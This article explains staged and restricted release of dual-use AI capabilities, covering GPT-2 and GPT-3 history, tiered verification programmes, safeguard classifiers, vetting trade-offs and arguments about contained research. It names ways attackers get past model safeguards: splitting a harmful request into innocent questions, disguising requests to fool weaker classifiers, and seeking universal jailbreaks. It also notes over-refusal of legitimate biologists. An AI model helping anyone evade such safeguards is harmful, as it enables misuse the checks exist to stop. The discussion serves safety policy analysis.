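# Staged release of high-stakes AI capabilities by domain and user group

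## Background: training, internal use and release are separate decisions

Staged release is the practice of opening an AI model, or one of its capabilities, in steps, with more users or more permitted uses at each step. OpenAI tried it in 2019 with a text generator because of concerns about fake news and online abuse. In 2026 the practice centres on dual-use capabilities, which can serve both protection and attack. A model that finds software flaws can help engineers repair them, but it can also help criminals break in. Similarly, biological knowledge that helps with a vaccine may help someone else with a weapon. Developers therefore open some of these capabilities to selected users or fields first, and to the general public later or not at all. Restricted release is the more exact term when the developer makes no firm promise of general access.

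The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, decides separately whether to train it, whether to use it internally, and whom to release it to. A company can train a model, use it internally for months, and never release it to anyone else.

### What each decision involves

Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. This takes a lot of computing power. A developer can decline to start a training run or delay it. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed such a delay in November 2026.

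Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for its own work, including AI research. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development, when the model is not yet operating, and from external deployment, when customers or the public can use it. Outside users typically get a version of the model with refusal training, content filters and usage limits. Staff often use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and they may let it read the company's private code or launch training runs.

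Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment affects later releases, because a company that uses its best models to speed up AI research is also shaping its next products. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, was starting to happen across the industry. Recursive self-improvement can also widen the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and the best one the public can use.

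Outsiders can study a released model and complain about it, but regulators can see few traces of internal use. The law is also unclear about whether internal use counts as deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, reviewed more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, expressly addresses internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that it leaves key terms such as "extensively" undefined. A federal bill introduced the same year, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, provided for enforcement only after a developer released a system externally.

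Release takes several forms. In the most open, an open-weight release, anyone can download the model's parameters. Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* warns that the developer cannot withdraw access afterwards. A middle option is an application programming interface (API), which lets users send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, uses the general term "structured access" for such arm's-length arrangements. They require the developer to restrict what users do and to stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. In the most closed form, only staff and a few outside testers can use the model. Contained research is a strict version of this, in which a secured organisation develops and uses a model with outside access closed or tightly limited.

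### Four positions on the three decisions

The main positions in the debate differ in which of the three decisions they would restrict.

| Position | Training | In-house use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained research with restricted release | Training goes on quickly inside secured laboratories. | Staff use the newest models at once, for AI research too. | Selected users or fields get the high-stakes capabilities, and the public may wait or go without. |
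| Acceleration | Developers train as fast as they can. | Developers use their own models as they see fit. | Everyone gets access soon, with few restrictions made in advance. |
| Moratorium | Developers stop training more capable models. | Staff stop using AI to improve frontier models. | No more capable models arrive for release while the halt lasts. |
| Slowing internal use | Training continues at a limited pace. | Rules limit how far models may build their successors. | Models go out after safety work and outside checks. |

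A moratorium here means a halt to frontier development for a time or until stated conditions are met. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement to slow down. The halt would have to cover work inside the companies. The simplest option listed in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, including those of internal models.

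Pacing is a milder approach that slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause but proposes "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. One possible method is a fixed waiting period after training, during which a new model may not be used for capability research. Supporters of contained research and supporters of slower internal use could agree on every release rule and still disagree about what should happen before release.

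### Ways to stage a release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) defines staged release as opening a system gradually over a predetermined period, using the time between stages to monitor and research possible harms. That definition suits a family of downloadable models. For a model behind an API, the term is looser and usually means that the developer starts with a narrow release, looks for problems, and then widens access. The developer can narrow the initial release in at least four ways.

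A developer can stage a release by model size, publishing a small version first and larger ones later. It can also stage by user group, starting with research partners or paying customers whom it has checked. The strictest form of this is a trusted access programme, which gives users capabilities that others are refused once they prove who they are and what they do. Finally, a developer can stage by field of use, permitting one kind of application and refusing another on the same model. To do this, it may rely on a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks or reroutes those in a restricted field.

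Staging by function means opening the model to many people but withholding some of its functions. The usual candidate is fine-tuning, which is further training on a user's own examples and can turn a general model into a specialised one. It is fairly easy to withhold because it runs on the developer's machines. Another candidate is scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. This is harder to withhold because users normally write their own, but a developer can keep its best scaffolding private for a while or limit how many requests a user sends.

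The value of staged release depends on how much more capable the new model is than the previous one and on how good the developer's other precautions are. Staging adds little protection if the model can do little that older ones could not, or if the developer has already found the dangerous capabilities in testing and can reliably block misuse. It helps most when a modest advance could make serious harm possible and nobody is confident that the tests or safeguards are good enough. Limited access then gives the developer a chance to find its mistakes while few people can exploit them.

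### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues a passage of text, in February 2019, but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) attributed the staged release to concern that people might use the larger models to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. The delay left time to study each version before the next was released, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) described the aim as giving society time to adapt.

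OpenAI staff had a second motive for withholding the model. They expected more dangerous models within a few years and wanted the field to practise caution before it became necessary. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral study based on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021, quotes a senior OpenAI employee who called the decision partly "a symbolic thing".

Four universities and institutes worked with OpenAI during the delay. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI wrote in November that the small difference between the last two scores made it more inclined to publish the largest version. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda,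 and OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which was too little to rely on the detector alone.

OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, but this offers limited reassurance because the company had mostly watched public forums. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that states and skilled criminal groups are much harder to observe. The lack of observed misuse also doesn't show that staging worked, since it is equally consistent with the model being too weak to be worth misusing.

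The episode more directly tested whether one laboratory could hold a capability back at all. In August OpenAI called coordination "difficult, but possible" and said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Shevlane puts the cost of the computing at roughly $25,000 to $50,000, which many research groups could afford, and most of the method was already public. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in June that he had copied the full model and would publish it. He changed his mind after a safety researcher argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm but that a norm of caution was worth protecting. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

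A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI objected for a different reason. They had built Grover, a comparable model trained on news articles, and shared its largest versions only with researchers who asked by email. Their lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that secrecy was the greater danger, because researchers could not build defences against a model they could not study.

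Shevlane judges the staged release "a partial success". He estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious actor could have downloaded something similar to the full model, less than the nine months OpenAI had taken. The delay could be much shorter in later cases. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

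OpenAI had negotiated at length with each research partner, so Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting participants once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, an idea that now looks prescient. But they also recognized that each additional partner made a leak or a hack more likely.

### GPT-3: access without a copy

In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an API only. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the model: sales would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. Access began with a private beta, a trial for invited users. Before anyone could launch a product built on GPT-3, OpenAI had to approve it, based partly on how open-ended the application was and who would use it.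 OpenAI could also cut off customers whose applications proved harmful.

Shevlane sees the change as more than commercial. Someone who downloads a model holds information, which is hard to take back, whereas someone who uses an API operates a tool that stays with its owner. He sees two advantages in API access. First, the developer can distinguish between uses of one model. GPT-2's staged release could only distinguish between model sizes, and size is a crude measure of danger because a larger model is also better at harmless tasks. Second, the developer can reverse a decision, so it can offer access to the strongest version early and tighten the rules if something goes wrong. In 2021, for instance, OpenAI's monitoring found that players of a text adventure game built on GPT-3 were generating sexual stories about children, and the company had the game's makers add a filter.

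People without access could get around the control. In 2020 Liam Porr, a Berkeley student who had no access of his own, got a doctoral student to run his prompts and posted the resulting self-help articles as if a person had written them. One reached the top of the forum Hacker News. Nothing in the text itself revealed the misuse, and Shevlane records that Porr ended the experiment by choice, without any intervention from OpenAI. The control also worked only as long as others could not easily build an equivalent model, and in GPT-3's case the expense of training slowed them down.

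In 2019 OpenAI mostly had to guess what a fluent text generator might do, but by 2026 developers were basing restrictions on measured hacking and biology capabilities. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of high-severity software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

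## How access is divided by field and by user

A developer that knows its model can find software flaws or help redesign a virus has to decide who may use those abilities and for what. The developer usually starts by measuring what the model can do, then sorts requests by field and danger, checks who is asking, and gives each approved user a level of access. Afterwards it monitors how people use that access, and withdraws or widens it.

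For cybersecurity, the fullest description of this process is a June 2025 strategy called differential access. It is meant to give defenders an advantage over attackers by shaping who can use advanced hacking capabilities. This requires getting those capabilities to defenders as well as preventing misuse. A company that considers only misuse may refuse a tool to hospitals and software maintainers while attackers get a similar one by stealing a model or using an open-weight model slightly behind the frontier.

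The strategy has three approaches for developers, with stricter ones for more dangerous models. Under Promote Access, for lower-risk capabilities, the developer opens the model widely and encourages defenders to adopt it, for instance with early access or financial help. Under Manage Access, for medium risks, the developer checks users' identities and gives priority to defenders whose work protects many others, such as software suppliers. Deny by Default is for the highest risks, such as a model that would give its users the attacking power of a nation state. Only a few selected defenders get access, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments do. A developer can mix these approaches and treat groups of defenders differently.

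The developer chooses among the approaches in six steps: it assesses the model, sets a goal, rates and selects defenders, settles on an approach, plans the organisational side, and plans the technical controls. It sets the goal before selecting defenders because the right defenders depend on the threat. A developer that wants fewer flaws in widely used open-source software would start with the people who maintain it, while one worried about power cuts would start with grid operators.

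### Measuring the capability

To assess the model, the developer has to look at its test scores and estimate what others could build on it through fine-tuning and scaffolding, and how much it would help defenders.

Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users. For chemical and biological weapons, the company's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists automated tests of the model, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from it, and a tabletop exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI specialists. Anthropic concluded that the model was more capable than its predecessor but still fell short of the next risk tier in the company's safety policy, so it kept the same restrictions on biology.

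An earlier test helped persuade Anthropic to make those restrictions broad. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, which gene therapies use to deliver genes. Anthropic had not trained its models for this task, yet the strongest outperformed specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and the company was no longer certain that blocking a short list of weapons-related questions was enough.

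Such tests don't clearly show how much harm a model could do. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) cites a finding that frontier models had more tacit knowledge of virology than 94% of expert virologists. But *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall help with virology-related laboratory work. The trial had limited power because many participants failed to finish the procedures with or without AI, and there were signs of help on individual steps. Today's models are also much stronger than those in the trial. Such trials are slow and expensive, so a developer usually has to set access rules for a model before anyone has run one on it.

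### Sorting requests by field and danger

Some requests are plainly harmless or plainly harmful, but whether many others are harmful depends on who is asking. Wybitul's example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. A filter that reads only the text has to treat the two alike. It can check the rest of the conversation for clues, but the user may have invented them.

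Wybitul proposes that developers sort a model's outputs into categories and attach a verification step to each. In pathogen biology, basic knowledge might be open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR might require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. The system would refuse a request in a restricted category until the user had completed the required verification. If the system could not confidently classify an answer, it could generate the answer but log it and put it through an extra safety review before showing it to the user.

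To draw up the categories, experts would break dangerous projects into smaller pieces of knowledge. Growing a hazardous pathogen, for example, requires knowing how to obtain, cultivate and purify it, and how to operate special equipment. The experts would rate each piece by how often people need it for harmless and for harmful work. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, since it lists the precursors of controlled compounds as well as the compounds themselves. Wybitul acknowledges that the method could fail when every piece of a harmful project is also essential to ordinary science.

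BioTIER, a set of 542 test questions that specialists wrote to check what models refuse, contains a more detailed map of biology. Marshall and colleagues divide the questions into three sets:

| Set | Examples | Who should get answers |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance (249 questions) | Obtaining live high-risk pathogens, evading the checks on orders for synthetic DNA | No general users. Biosecurity specialists might get access after in-depth vetting, to test what a model can still do. |
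| Biomedical dual-use research of concern (149) | General methods of virus engineering, measuring quantities of a pathogen | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology (144) | Harmless topics, and high-level or widely known facts about risky ones | Everyone |

A trusted access programme for biology could open the middle set, which contains work that many virologists do routinely and most other people never need. An extra tag marks questions about pathogens that governments regulate, so a developer could also restrict access by organism.

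Wybitul would put most grey-zone biology behind some form of verification, while Marshall and colleagues want to restrict only a tiny fraction of the field and never refuse the rest. Wybitul's antibody question falls into the strictest category of his example, but it is general enough that it might well count as Related Biology in BioTIER. How much a scientist can do without credentials therefore depends heavily on where the experts draw these lines.

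The choice also affects how easily an attacker can avoid refusal by splitting up a request. Instead of asking how to make a virus evade immunity, the attacker can ask a series of innocent-looking questions and combine the answers. Wybitul's default refusal makes this much harder if those questions are restricted too, because the attacker then needs credentials to get them answered. But so do honest users. Marshall and colleagues point out that an attacker can also take each question to whichever company's model will answer it. They want developers to adopt a common minimum because no single developer can prevent this.

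### Enforcing the categories

One of the three main ways a developer could enforce such categories, according to Wybitul, is to train a separate model for each level of access. This would be very secure, since a model can't output information it never learned, but the developer might have to maintain dozens of versions.

The developer could instead confine restricted knowledge to small "expert modules" within one model. It would first make a model unlearn the restricted material, then train a new model to imitate that one, adding a module for each restricted category. During this training, virology examples would adjust only the virology module. The new model would then activate that module to answer virology questions. A mechanism outside the model would detect the activation, check whether the user had permission, and block the answer if not. An attacker who kept the module from activating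 would also lose access to the knowledge stored in it. This design is still theoretical, and Wybitul says it needs testing.

The practical option is the safeguard classifier, which developers can update quickly because it is separate from the main model. But to avoid slowing down every answer, developers sometimes use a classifier less capable than the model it supervises, and a skilled attacker may be able to disguise a request well enough to fool it.

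### Fable and Mythos: one model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic used classifiers to divide access to one model, which it released under two names with different safeguards. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, most of them already in Project Glasswing, its early-access scheme for defenders. Fable's classifiers screen for requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos users.

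When a classifier detects a restricted request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable's place, and the user receives a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk tasks. A user whose harmless request is flagged by mistake still receives a useful answer, although not from the best model.

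In early testing, Anthropic ran an external bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses in the safeguards. More than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the safeguards across many kinds of request. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief testing period. Anthropic thinks that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

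This caution restricted harmless users. Anthropic reported that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the effect depended heavily on the user's field. Someone writing a marketing plan might never notice them, but most of a working biologist's professional questions went to the weaker model because Anthropic had chosen to reroute most requests in biology and chemistry. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends the decision on the grounds that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

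The company has since narrowed the restrictions. Its revised biology classifier fires 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, although requests involving research and development in the life sciences still go to the Opus models. In cybersecurity, users of Fable 5.1 may now search for vulnerabilities, but the classifiers still redirect requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), scan compiled programs for flaws, or carry out penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic estimates that users of its coding tool see about 60% fewer interventions per session as a result of these changes.

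Wybitul argues that verification can reduce over-refusal without making anyone worse off. If a developer asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, users can either accept the refusal as before or provide credentials and get an answer. He estimates that even requiring verification for every pathogen-related request would affect only 0.85% of all queries. The argument is sound as long as verification is available, but at first it wasn't for biologists using Fable. In August 2026, two months after the launch, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus-class models, and the access programme for life scientists had only just enrolled its first participants.

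### Rating defenders and choosing who comes first

Developers who follow the differential access strategy rate defenders on maturity and criticality. Maturity is how well an organisation can use a powerful hacking tool and keep it secure. Criticality is how much other organisations, or society at large, depend on the organisation. In general, the more capable the model, the more mature a user has to be to get access.

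This is a problem for organisations that are critical but immature. A hospital with few security staff may need more help than a large software company, but it is also more likely to lose control of a dangerous tool. The strategy's four example schemes show some ways round this.

One proposal is an accelerator for companies that protect critical national infrastructure. Many start-ups and established suppliers would get early access and financial incentives to build products for this infrastructure, so a water company could buy protection without running the model itself. Another proposal would give many independent security researchers monitored access to dual-use functions, such as writing exploits, so that they could improve open-source software. A third would bring together a smaller group of "keystone defenders", highly trusted organisations that would experiment with new capabilities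 and fix flaws quickly. Project Glasswing most closely resembles this third proposal.

The last scheme is for the most dangerous models. A government or developer would keep the model almost entirely to itself but use it to stage realistic attacks on other organisations' systems, to show them their weaknesses. The organisations would benefit from the capability without being able to misuse it.

### Checking who the user is

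For moderate risks, Wybitul suggests that developers use existing identity services, at a one-time cost of less than $2 per user. These checks discourage misuse because people know they can be traced, and they leave a record for investigators, but they can't show what someone intends to do. For high-risk categories, he would rely on existing certificates, such as government permits to handle dangerous pathogens.

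The most detailed live example is Anthropic's scheme for security professionals. It began as a single level of access to less powerful models. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three tiers, which cover the Mythos models and recent Opus and Sonnet models:

| Tier | What it unlocks | Who qualifies | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | No default limit |
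| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, building attack tools, developing exploits | Testing firms and in-house teams whose main work is attacking systems in order to test them | Up to 75 per organisation |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations that can show they have authority to test such systems and that the tier below is not enough | Up to 25 per organisation |

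Higher levels of access have much more demanding checks. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work. An organisation gives its registration details and confirms that it has certain security controls. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs independent evidence of its work, such as a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. The target for these decisions is two weeks, but they currently take longer because of high demand. Specialized Access has no target time, and Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government.

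Some activities are prohibited in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage. Approval in one field doesn't carry over to another, so a penetration tester with the highest clearance for hacking still faces the ordinary restrictions on biology.

Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems, so a security firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs separate permission. The simplest arrangement is a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives a finished product, such as a report, without sending prompts or seeing the raw output. An understaffed hospital can then benefit from a model it could not safely run itself.

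Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can get Defense Access if they pay for a subscription, but the two higher tiers are open only to organisations. Small firms can qualify for Red Team Access if they have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and can show public information about their services and evidence of recent work. An independent exploit developer would have to join or found such a firm to get this access.

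An applicant's location and customers can also count against it. Under an earlier October version of the programme's rules, Anthropic considered whether someone could legally compel an organisation to hand over its access, and was more cautious with organisations that mainly served military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Wybitul worries about researchers in countries where the required certificates don't exist, and suggests working with regional authorities and approving people by hand in the meantime. That would help, but manual review takes far more effort than an automated identity check, so these applicants are likely to wait longer.

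### Programmes for biologists

Anthropic's counterpart for biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives approved researchers a Mythos model with safeguards designed for professional research and development, while the restrictions in other fields stay in place. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and planned to begin with a few researchers from a range of organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can now apply for access to the newest model.

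OpenAI has separate access programs for security work and biology. The security program is called Trusted Access for Cyber. The biology program, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, offers a less restricted version of OpenAI's services to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls, among other things. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can hinder legitimate researchers.

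OpenAI's biology scheme thus has no obvious place for an individual, whereas Anthropic's lowest cyber tier does. One plausible reason is that a biologist's safety controls usually belong to the laboratory. An institution can show that it stores pathogens securely and supervises experiments, but someone working alone has little comparable evidence. The scheme therefore disadvantages independent scientists and small companies without such an agreement, however careful they may be.

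### How much vetting can achieve

Even good vetting can admit some malicious users and refuse many legitimate ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people apply to a programme and 100 of them (0.1%) are malicious. If the vetting catches 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest, it admits 5 malicious users and refuses 4,995 legitimate ones. About 98% of the people refused are legitimate, because legitimate applicants are so much more common.

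Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a misuse would do. Let *b* be the average benefit of admitting a legitimate user and *C* the average harm from admitting a malicious one. Compared with letting everyone in, vetting prevents 95*C* of harm and gives up 4,995*b* of benefit, so it is worthwhile if *C* is more than about 53 times *b*. Compared with letting nobody in, the programme brings 94,905*b* of benefit and causes 5*C* of harm, so it is worthwhile if *C* is less than about 19,000 times *b*.

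Many ordinary computer crimes could fall between these two limits, but a pandemic probably would not. If each of the five malicious users had an independent one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 41%. A 95% catch rate is therefore far too low for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe.

The developer could vet more strictly. If it caught 99% of malicious applicants but wrongly refused 20% of the others, it would admit 1 malicious user instead of 5, but refuse 19,980 legitimate ones. For each additional malicious user kept out, it would refuse nearly 3,750 more legitimate users. The developer could also make the programme much smaller. With 1,000 applicants and the original error rates, it would admit an expected 0.05 malicious users and wrongly refuse about 50 legitimate ones. This is the reasoning behind Deny by Default. A third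 option is to close the most dangerous functions to everyone, as Marshall and colleagues recommend for the Catastrophe Avoidance set, with a possible exception for specially vetted biosecurity experts.

Reality is likely to be worse than the example in two ways. First, vetting is best at catching careless people, so the malicious applicants who pass are more likely to have a real company, convincing papers or a job at an approved organisation. They may also be the most capable of doing harm.

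Second, attackers can take over an approved user's account instead of applying. The example programme has 94,905 legitimate users, and if attackers took over one in 10,000 of their accounts, they would gain access nine or ten times, about twice as often as by fooling the vetting. This is why Anthropic also sets security requirements for the users it approves. Even Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, and from 15 December 2026 it will require a form that resists phishing and will no longer allow long-lived access keys. For Red Team Access, organisations must also confirm that they carry out background checks and control the devices their staff use.

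### Monitoring, withdrawing and widening access

Because some malicious users will get access, developers also monitor what approved users do. By default, Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers on Mythos models for 30 days. It says this helps it detect attacks spread over many requests, which a classifier that checks one message at a time could miss. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people may then review it.

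The obvious objection is privacy, since a verification scheme connects a person's real identity to what they ask, and a security team's questions may reveal where its employer is vulnerable. Anthropic says that it doesn't train new models on the retained data, that it logs every time an employee looks at it, and that it deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. Wybitul recommends tools such as Anthropic's Clio, which analyses how people use a model while protecting their privacy. Such tools work well for spotting general patterns, but investigating one suspected attacker will still require someone to read that person's requests.

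Anthropic is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. Automated monitoring continues, but by default the customer does any human review. This should reassure an honest bank or hospital. It offers weaker protection against a fraudulent organisation, or a dishonest employee in charge of the reviews, because whoever investigates an alarm could also have caused it. Until the system is ready, eligible organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep it.

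Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. It can also remove users who offer the model to outside customers without permission. Withdrawing access stops further use, but it can't take back an exploit or laboratory protocol the user already has. Monitoring is therefore most useful when an attack takes many steps and the developer can interrupt it partway, and does little good when a single answer is enough.

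Access can also widen, sometimes quickly. Shortly before Fable 5 appeared, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model generally. It launched Fable 5 on 9 June, having decided that its new classifiers were good enough. By autumn it had allowed all Fable users to search for software flaws and invited individual security researchers to apply for access to Mythos.

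Cheaper models are catching up with the ones that developers restricted first. With its safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a test of hacking ability, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic now applies the same three tiers to both. If a developer restricted only its most powerful model, its next most powerful would soon have the same capability, so it has to keep testing all its models and restrict each one that gains the capability.

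## The case for fast research in containment with restricted release

Access rules of this kind apply to existing models and let a developer build the next one as quickly as it can. Supporters of contained research think this is the right arrangement.

### The argument

The case rests on five premises:

1. Misuse requires access, so a developer can prevent misuse by choosing its users.
2. Safety research and defensive tools need the most capable models, so somebody has to build those models.
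3. Rivals will not stop, so a careful developer that stops only hands the lead to a less careful one.
4. A secured laboratory can hold a dangerous model without letting anyone steal it and without losing control of it.
5. The developer can widen release as its safeguards mature, so most people only have to wait.

On this argument, a careful developer should advance capabilities quickly in a secured laboratory and give the dangerous ones only to selected users until its safeguards are good enough to release them to everyone else.

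All five premises are mostly empirical, although the one about rivals is a prediction and may depend on what the careful developer does. The argument also depends on a value judgement, because a laboratory accident could harm people who never agreed to the research, and a supporter has to think that risk worth taking.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes three abilities that help people develop advanced AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a development involves. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

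Contained research relies heavily on safety progress, which the newest models are supposed to speed up, and on risk evaluation, because someone has to judge when a model is fit for wider release. It makes little use of capability restraint in Carlsmith's sense, because capabilities keep growing inside the laboratory even when release is restricted. If tests there revealed a danger, the developer would learn of it early but would have no plan for stopping. Carlsmith thinks people should at least be "building the brakes", so that they can slow development if the evidence gets worse.

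### Misuse and access

Restricting access to a model keeps people without access from misusing it, but attackers may be able to get the same capability from an open-weight model or a less cautious company. If so, the developer could still do its research in private, but it would have much less reason to keep the results from the public.

Even where restriction delays attackers, its value depends on whether the capability helps attackers more than defenders. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends spreading a dual-use technology widely if it favours defence, and restricting it if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. The paper would restrict biological capabilities because an engineered pathogen can spread while scientists are still looking for a cure. It would also restrict capabilities for attacking critical infrastructure. Known flaws in power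 and water systems can stay open for years, because companies often can't interrupt a system to repair it or depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. A web browser that updates itself every few weeks is much easier to defend. The case for restriction is therefore stronger in some fields than in others, even within cybersecurity.

It also covers only misuse by outsiders. An employee, or the model itself, could cause harm before any release, and some critics consider internal use the greater danger.

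### Whether safety work needs newer models

Claude Mythos Preview is good evidence that training more capable general models gives defenders better tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes the model's security skill to its general ability with complex software, since a model that can understand and modify such software can also find and fix its flaws.

The main hope for safety research is that AI systems will do much of the work. Carlsmith thinks human researchers are too scarce and too slow for alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. But this is a reason to use good models for alignment research, which a laboratory could do with the models it already has. Carlsmith wants alignment research to continue while capability development slows.

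A supporter of fast research also has to show that the next model will improve safety more than it adds to the danger. Some failures may well appear only in stronger systems, which would be a reason to build them. The developer would then face new failures with each model, along with the means to study them. If the next model would not bring a net safety benefit, a developer could slow down with little loss of safety, and competition would be the main reason left for speed.

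### Rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect a voluntary moratorium to hold. Armies want exactly the hazardous capabilities that would trigger it, and without verification each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret.

Carlsmith replies that people often overstate how bad the incentives are. Suppose a country believes that the risk of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, the country has good reason to rush too, because this lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and gives it more influence over what follows. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. Each side may therefore prefer to go slowly as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working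 together. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does.

In a stag hunt, assuming a rival won't stop can help make that assumption true. Carlsmith concedes that a government that doesn't believe in the danger might rush regardless. He is more hopeful about rivalry between companies in one country, because their government can slow all of them at once. The assumption that rivals won't stop could therefore be right about foreign competitors but wrong about domestic ones.

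A developer that gets ahead could use its lead to slow down and work on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". This is probably the best argument for a careful company to move fast. However, the company can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts, and if every company is racing for a lead, none is likely to have a large one.

Racing may also provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival states can already sabotage each other's AI projects by stealing weights, corrupting training runs or, in the extreme case, striking data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Rivals have most reason to fear a fast, secret project, so they recommend inspections and other forms of transparency. They also worry that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk. By comparison, before the first atomic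 test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

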